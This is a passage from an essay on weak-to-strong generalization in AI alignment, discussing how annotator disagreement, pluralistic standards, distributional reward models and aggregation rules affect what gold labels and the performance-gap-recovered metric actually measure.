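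A low score doesn't prove that a model has no stable values, because the prompts ask it to argue for a side, and a debater with firm opinions could write both essays. Two refusals also count as full agreement, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score high while consistently favoring bad values. Still, many of these chatbots had already been trained on human preferences, and that training evidently didn't give them positions that stay the same when the framing changes.

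Neither study measures whether a reward model that predicts human labels more accurately produces a chatbot that behaves better. Tao and Li did train chatbots on weak models' labels, as did Jeon and colleagues, but both teams had other models grade the replies. Training on preferences clearly affects how a chatbot behaves, but it is still largely unknown how closely that behavior follows the recovered judgments, especially outside ordinary conversation.

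### Cases that nobody can label

Testing the fifth claim would require gold labels for cases that annotators can't assess, and annotators can't provide those labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that researchers will have no ground truth for tasks beyond human evaluation. Every held-out pair in a preference dataset is therefore a case that someone considered within an annotator's abilities. The cases that matter most are different, such as emergencies or a million lines of code with a hidden danger. Gabriel notes that people's choices are reliable evidence only about situations they encounter, although rare situations may matter a great deal morally.

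Experts or later events may settle some of these cases, for instance by revealing that the code was dangerous. But such facts won't settle a disagreement about whether the benefit was worth the danger.

Researchers can study the problem indirectly by training on easy cases and testing on hard ones whose answers they know. Burns and colleagues did this with chess puzzles, using correct labels throughout. Models trained only on easy puzzles also improved on moderately difficult ones, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse. In preliminary tests on language tasks, training on only the easiest examples worked much better, though GPT-4 had estimated which examples were easy.

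There is also some evidence that a student can go beyond what people have shown it. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained on unlabeled pictures. The students recovered about 58% and 42% of the gap, and they can't have been repeating human answers from pretraining because it included no labels. This makes it more plausible that a future model could apply a concept it worked out for itself, but the researchers could confirm the result only because people had already labeled the pictures.

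Two students with perfect scores on value judgments can have learned different things. One might predict what annotators would say, while the other applies the annotators' own idea of safety with more knowledge than they have. Both call an ordinary recipe safe and a bomb recipe dangerous. Given code with a flaw that no reviewer would notice, the first student calls it safe, because the reviewers would, and the second calls it dangerous. If the test labels cover only cases that people judged correctly, both students have the same PGR.

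The village might likewise face something new, such as organ transplants. The anthropologist could predict the villagers' first reaction or their decision after a year of argument, and these may differ. There may also be no definite answer to predict. Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when a person's corrected wishes are unpredictable or could go several ways, and he wants an AI to leave such questions open until people have decided. A reward model can't leave them open, because it scores each reply and so ranks one above the others.

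### If only the method is on trial

The strongest defense of these experiments is that they don't need most of the argument. They test how well a weak supervisor can bring out what a strong model knows. Burns and colleagues count it as an advantage that researchers can use the setup with any task that interests them. The labels only have to define a target that the strong model can learn and the weak model gets partly wrong; they don't have to be correct.

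Burns and colleagues state the matching assumption under the heading "No need to solve human values." They assume that people can align a superhuman AI researcher without first settling the hard philosophical questions about values and how to combine them. The system would only have to be aligned well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes," and it would then help align more capable systems. They hope to elicit judgments about whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether behavior follows an instruction and whether code is secure. Majoritarians, pluralists and defenders of idealized judgment could agree on much of this.

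They also assume that the concept people want, such as honesty, is natural to the future model, meaning that the model already represents it clearly enough for training to bring it out. They don't think either assumption holds by default, and call for work to test the assumptions or make them true.

Under this defense, a finding about which training method recovers more of the target would still hold even if every annotator had been wrong about harm. Suppose someone swaps every gold label in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, so that the target is the more harmful reply. With ordinary training, a reward model would learn roughly the same scores with the signs reversed. The supervisor, student and ceiling would each keep about the same accuracy on the swapped labels, so PGR would barely change.

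If PGR would be just as high for a student that had learned to prefer harm, as in the same example, a high PGR can't be evidence that the student's values are good. This defense therefore supports only the claim that a method recovers more of whatever its supervisor was trying to teach. Anyone who also claims that the resulting model is aligned with human values would still have to defend the five claims.

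The target may matter even for claims about methods. Gabriel criticizes what he calls the "simple thesis," that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximizes a reward, so it fits more easily with moral theories that add up good outcomes than with theories built on rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. Similarly, a reward model that gives each reply one score is better suited to a standard that trades helpfulness against harm than to one that gives an affected group a veto.

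Weak-to-strong methods also depend on what the strong model already represents. A method that corrects weak labels using the strong model's representation of harm could work well on the original HH-RLHF labels and fail on the reversed ones. The same basic method recovered far more of the performance gap on language tasks than on ChatGPT preferences, so success with one target is weak evidence about another. To argue that a method would work for honesty in a superhuman system, researchers would need to test it on targets that a model represents about as clearly as honesty. Nobody yet knows how to show this for a model that doesn't exist.

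## Other standards an experiment could use

The target in a weak-to-strong experiment doesn't have to be one label per item. If several people have judged each item, researchers could score the student against each group's labels separately, against the whole spread of answers, or only on items where people agree. They could also collect new labels by giving judges published principles to apply, or by asking annotators again once they know more. No weak-to-strong study appears to have used separate gold labels for different annotators or groups, so most of the evidence on these options comes from ordinary classifiers and reward models.

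### A separate score for each group

Suppose a dataset records which group each annotator belongs to. Researchers could compute PGR once for each group *g*, using that group's test labels and a ceiling model trained on that group's labels, and report the lowest result:

$$\text{PGR}_g = \frac{A_g(\text{student}) - A_g(\text{weak})}{A_g(\text{ceiling}_g) - A_g(\text{weak})}$$

The invented groups A and B disagreed on 20 of 100 items. The student's PGR was 0.50 against A's labels and 0.39 against B's, so the reported figure would be 0.39.

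A high figure would mean that the student recovered much of what a strong model could learn from any of the groups. An overall score can't show this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall rate of 50% exactly right, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

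Weak-to-strong researchers already report worst-group results for images. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), a modified training method raised average accuracy on a set of bird photographs by about 7% in relative terms, and worst-group accuracy by about 21%. But the groups consist of photographs rather than annotators, and every photograph has one right answer.

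When groups of annotators disagree, a student that gives a single answer per item cannot match every group on every item. In the example, a student as good as the ceiling models on the items the groups agree on could match the less favored group on at most 10 of the 20 disputed items, which limits the lowest PGR across the groups to 0.56. A student could do better if each question came with the name of the group whose judgment it should predict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this ability to reflect a requested perspective *steerable pluralism*.

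The main weakness is that the result depends on how researchers draw the groups. Smaller groups give noisier scores, and the lowest of several noisy scores will usually be too low, because it tends to come from a group whose sample happened to score low. Larger groups hide more disagreement among their members. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, such as liberals or women, agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

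An experiment could model individual annotators instead. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model with a separate output for each annotator. On seven tasks involving hate speech and emotions, it predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. They point out that majority labels can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. If two posts contain the same phrase but go to different annotators, one majority may call the phrase hateful and the other may not.

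*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose whose judgments count. Its system learns to predict how each annotator would rate an online comment. The user specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system selects annotators who fit and combines their predicted ratings. Its predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

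Individual gold labels require a lot of work from each person. The 18 annotators in Davani and colleagues' hate speech data labeled about 4,800 posts each on average, whereas PRISM's 1,500 participants gave far fewer ratings each. A dataset can therefore describe a few people in detail or many people roughly. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) tries to avoid this tradeoff by inferring groups of annotators with similar values from the labels themselves. Wu and Bodhwani caution that an inferred group can predict labels well without corresponding to any stable value or community.

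*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest weak-to-strong precedent. It uses several weak models to stand in for people with different opinions, and the student learns a distribution over their answers. But the tasks are answering science exam questions and picking out details, such as a restaurant's name, from spoken requests. When the weak models disagree about a science question, at least one of them is wrong. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) found that fairness can carry over from a weak model to a strong one, especially when the training of both encourages it. But fairness here concerns how a model treats different people, and a model could treat everyone equally by the standards of a single group.

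### Matching the spread of answers

The gold label could be the share of annotators who chose each reply, instead of a single winner. The student would state a probability and be graded with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a model its best expected score when it reports the true share.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer reply A and 40% prefer B. One model gives A a probability of 0.6, and another gives it 0.95. The table shows each model's average penalty under two proper scoring rules when a randomly chosen annotator supplies the answer. It also includes an undecided model for comparison.

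| Probability given to A | Squared error (Brier score) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 0.95 | 0.363 | 1.229 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The first two models both pick A, so they have the same accuracy. Under either scoring rule, the overconfident model scores worse than one that gives each reply an equal chance of being preferred.

PGR can also be calculated from these penalties. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines it using excess risk, the penalty beyond the unavoidable minimum, here 0.24. If the supervisor gives A a probability of 0.95, the student 0.80 and the ceiling 0.65, their excess squared errors are 0.1225, 0.04 and 0.0025, and PGR is about 69%. Accuracy would show no gap to recover, because all three pick A.

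Researchers don't need many votes per item for this comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proves that having only a few annotators adds the same expected squared error to every model's score. With four annotators and an item on which people split 60/40, the added error is 0.06. This error cancels out of PGR, although a small test set would still give a noisy result.

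Additional votes matter for interpreting a split. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines hate speech labels from three annotators per post and acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean one annotator misread the post. A student model that predicts such splits well may have learned where annotators are careless.

This standard could also change which training methods look best. The confidence loss from the original experiments pushes a student toward certainty. If supervisor and student both give A the correct probability of 0.6, and the student's own rounded answer has a weight of 0.75, the training target becomes 0.9. Ordinary alignment training may have a similar effect. Sorensen and colleagues compared the distribution of models' answers to survey questions with that of people in the United States, using a distance that is 0 when the two match. For Google's Gemma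 model, the distance was 0.36 before alignment training and 0.52 after.

Several reward models now represent disagreement directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides them into models that learn separate scores for groups or individuals and models that give each reply a distribution of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, developed an early method of the latter type. One version gives each reply an average score μ and a spread σ, and predicts that people will prefer A to B with probability

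$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. A large spread means that people's scores for the reply probably differ, for reasons that aren't in its text.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF by mixing its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without telling the model which was which. The replies' text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. It could explain only 53% for the mixture, so the method detected that the labels followed two standards.

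They also used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply for 25% of these prompts. Another version of their model ranked replies by a very pessimistic estimate of their scores, and it preferred the harmful reply for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. But they created the conflict by combining two tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method finds disagreements about values within one task.

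*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test by comparing a model's predicted scores with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. The more the raters disagreed, the more often the predicted distribution had more than one peak. Comparisons alone can't determine such distributions, because doubling every average and every spread in the formula above leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* therefore adds rough labels for how good each reply is.

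Halpern and colleagues use several reward models to represent disagreement among annotators, chosen so that the share of models that score a reply higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. On four datasets, two to four models together had a lower squared error than any single model that gives all-or-nothing answers. That baseline is weak, since a single model that reported a probability of 0.6 for a pair of replies that split annotators 60/40 would match them exactly. The advantage of using several models is that each ranks replies consistently, so developers could train a chatbot on each.

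A student model with a high distributional score can predict how annotators divide, but that doesn't determine what a chatbot should do. The percentages on each side also don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users feel this way, a student model could predict the 80/20 split perfectly without learning that the other 20% may need the information to afford college.

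### Testing only where people agree

Researchers could also train on all the data but calculate PGR only on test items where nearly all annotators agree. They could report a separate result for the contested items, unless the dataset leaves them out, as ETHICS does.

A high score on items that the annotators agree on would mean that the student has recovered their shared judgments. These judgments are close to what Sorensen and colleagues call correct answers, which either can be verified conclusively or would win agreement from an overwhelming majority of people with different backgrounds. Such a score is much easier to interpret than one that mixes shared judgments with one worker's preferences.

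As with ETHICS, some contested items will still pass the filter by chance, though far fewer if ten people judge each item than if three do. A strict filter can also leave very little data. In Ali and colleagues' study, raters using a five-point scale gave differing ratings on about 85% of the 1,761 items, so requiring identical ratings would leave roughly 260.

The main weakness is that leaving out contested cases can make a task look nearly solved. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 against conventional labels, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Its score fell to 0.73 when the evaluation took account of labels from people outside the majority. Kraus and Kroll also point out that excluding disputed items assumes each item has one true answer that disagreement obscures. People dispute whether there is one true answer to a question such as whether it's wrong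 to smack a dog.

Filtering the training data is a separate decision. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on all individual ratings, majority votes, averages, one rater's answers, and only items with complete agreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, which may be partly because it left about three times as many training examples. Less toxic output also isn't necessarily closer to what the raters wanted.

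Contested questions may also need a different test. Under what Sorensen and colleagues call *Overton pluralism*, a good reply presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring coverage, the share of people's views that the reply includes, and validity, the share of views in the reply that people support. If surveys found four common positions on disciplining a pet, a reply that presented three of them and invented another would score 75% on both. Someone would still have to decide how much support makes a view reasonable. If that threshold were too low, the reply would present fringe claims as serious alternatives.

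### Published principles and the judges who apply them

Researchers could also write the standard down, train judges to apply it, and use the judges' verdicts as gold labels. A student with a high PGR would then have learned to apply a standard that anyone can read and criticize.

Members of the public can help write the standard. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Judges in a weak-to-strong experiment could apply rules like these to pairs of replies. The rules would have more public backing than one worker's idea of harm, but a vote tends to favor statements with broad support, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that a collective constitution preserves the full range of disagreement.

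Judges also rely on their own views wherever the principles are vague or conflict. To measure the effect, researchers could have two panels apply the same principles independently. If the panels agreed on 95% of pairs covered by a single principle but only 60% of pairs where principles conflict, PGR on the second group would depend heavily on which panel supplied the labels.

Researchers could have judges rate each reply on each principle separately, which would show where the principles conflict. Suppose a tired user asks what might be wrong. Reply A gets 8 for accuracy and 3 for reassurance, while reply B gets 5 and 7. B wins 12 to 11 if the two principles count equally, but A wins 19 to 17 if accuracy counts double. Sorensen and colleagues recommend reporting results for every objective so that other people can apply their own weights. They acknowledge that this won't satisfy philosophers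 who believe that some values can't be traded off.

### Asking again when people know more

Gold labels could also come from annotators who have had more time, learned relevant facts or discussed the case. The same people would label every pair once at the start and again afterwards. Researchers would train the supervisor on the first set of labels and test the student on both sets. This would help distinguish a student that corrects its supervisor's judgments from one that substitutes its own.

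Suppose a student contradicts the annotators' first labels on 200 of 1,000 pairs. After reading an explanation of each pair, the annotators change their minds on 60 of those 200 and on 40 of the other 800. The student's disagreements would then be a good predictor of where people reconsider. On the other 140 disputed pairs, the annotators still rejected the student's answer after reading the explanation, so the student either made a mistake or applied a different standard.

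People sometimes change their answers for no reason, especially on close calls, so the experiment would need a control group that labels the pairs twice without the explanations. Removing a few careless annotators wouldn't solve this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people judged similar cases of harm and found that inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

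The main weakness is that whoever chooses the information can influence the result. An explanation that describes a dog's fear will probably persuade different people than one that describes the dog biting a child. If the strong model writes the explanations, it may persuade people to accept its own standard, and this would count as success under the new labels. In a discussion, confident speakers could have the same effect.

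Reflection may also not produce agreement. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they assessed. Gordon and colleagues expect much of the disagreement over questions such as what counts as harassment to remain after clearer instructions and discussion. After reflection, researchers would have better-informed labels but would still need a way to handle the differences.

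### Who chooses the standard

One objection to all these proposals is that someone still has to choose the groups, the principles, the information or the rule for combining answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that even methods designed for diversity can select one answer and discard other acceptable ones. Giving every perspective the same weight doesn't avoid the problem either. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two then increases its influence without anyone changing their mind.

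The reply is that people can examine a choice once researchers report it, and can test what happens under a different one. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that makes this easy:

$$w = \left(\frac{j_1^{\,p} + j_2^{\,p} + \dots + j_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *j*₁ to *j*ₙ are the people's ratings of a reply, and *p* determines how much the lowest ratings count. At *p* = 1 the result is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls it approaches the lowest rating. Suppose three people rate reply X 9, 9 and 2, and all rate reply Y 6. X has the higher average, but Y scores higher once *p* falls to about 0.4. Anyone who prefers X must defend giving relatively little weight to the person who rated it 2, or argue that the three people's ratings aren't comparable.

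Jury learning similarly makes explicit whose judgments are used. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in a large toxicity dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision.

A published standard can still be unfair, and researchers could still try many standards and report the one with the highest PGR. They can prevent this by naming the standard before they test the student. Researchers comparing training methods may not need to agree on a standard. If one method wins with every plausible group of annotators and every reasonable weighting, its advantage doesn't depend on whose standard is right. The confidence loss might not win under every standard, because it could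 make a student more accurate on items where annotators agree but worse at predicting how opinions divide on the others.
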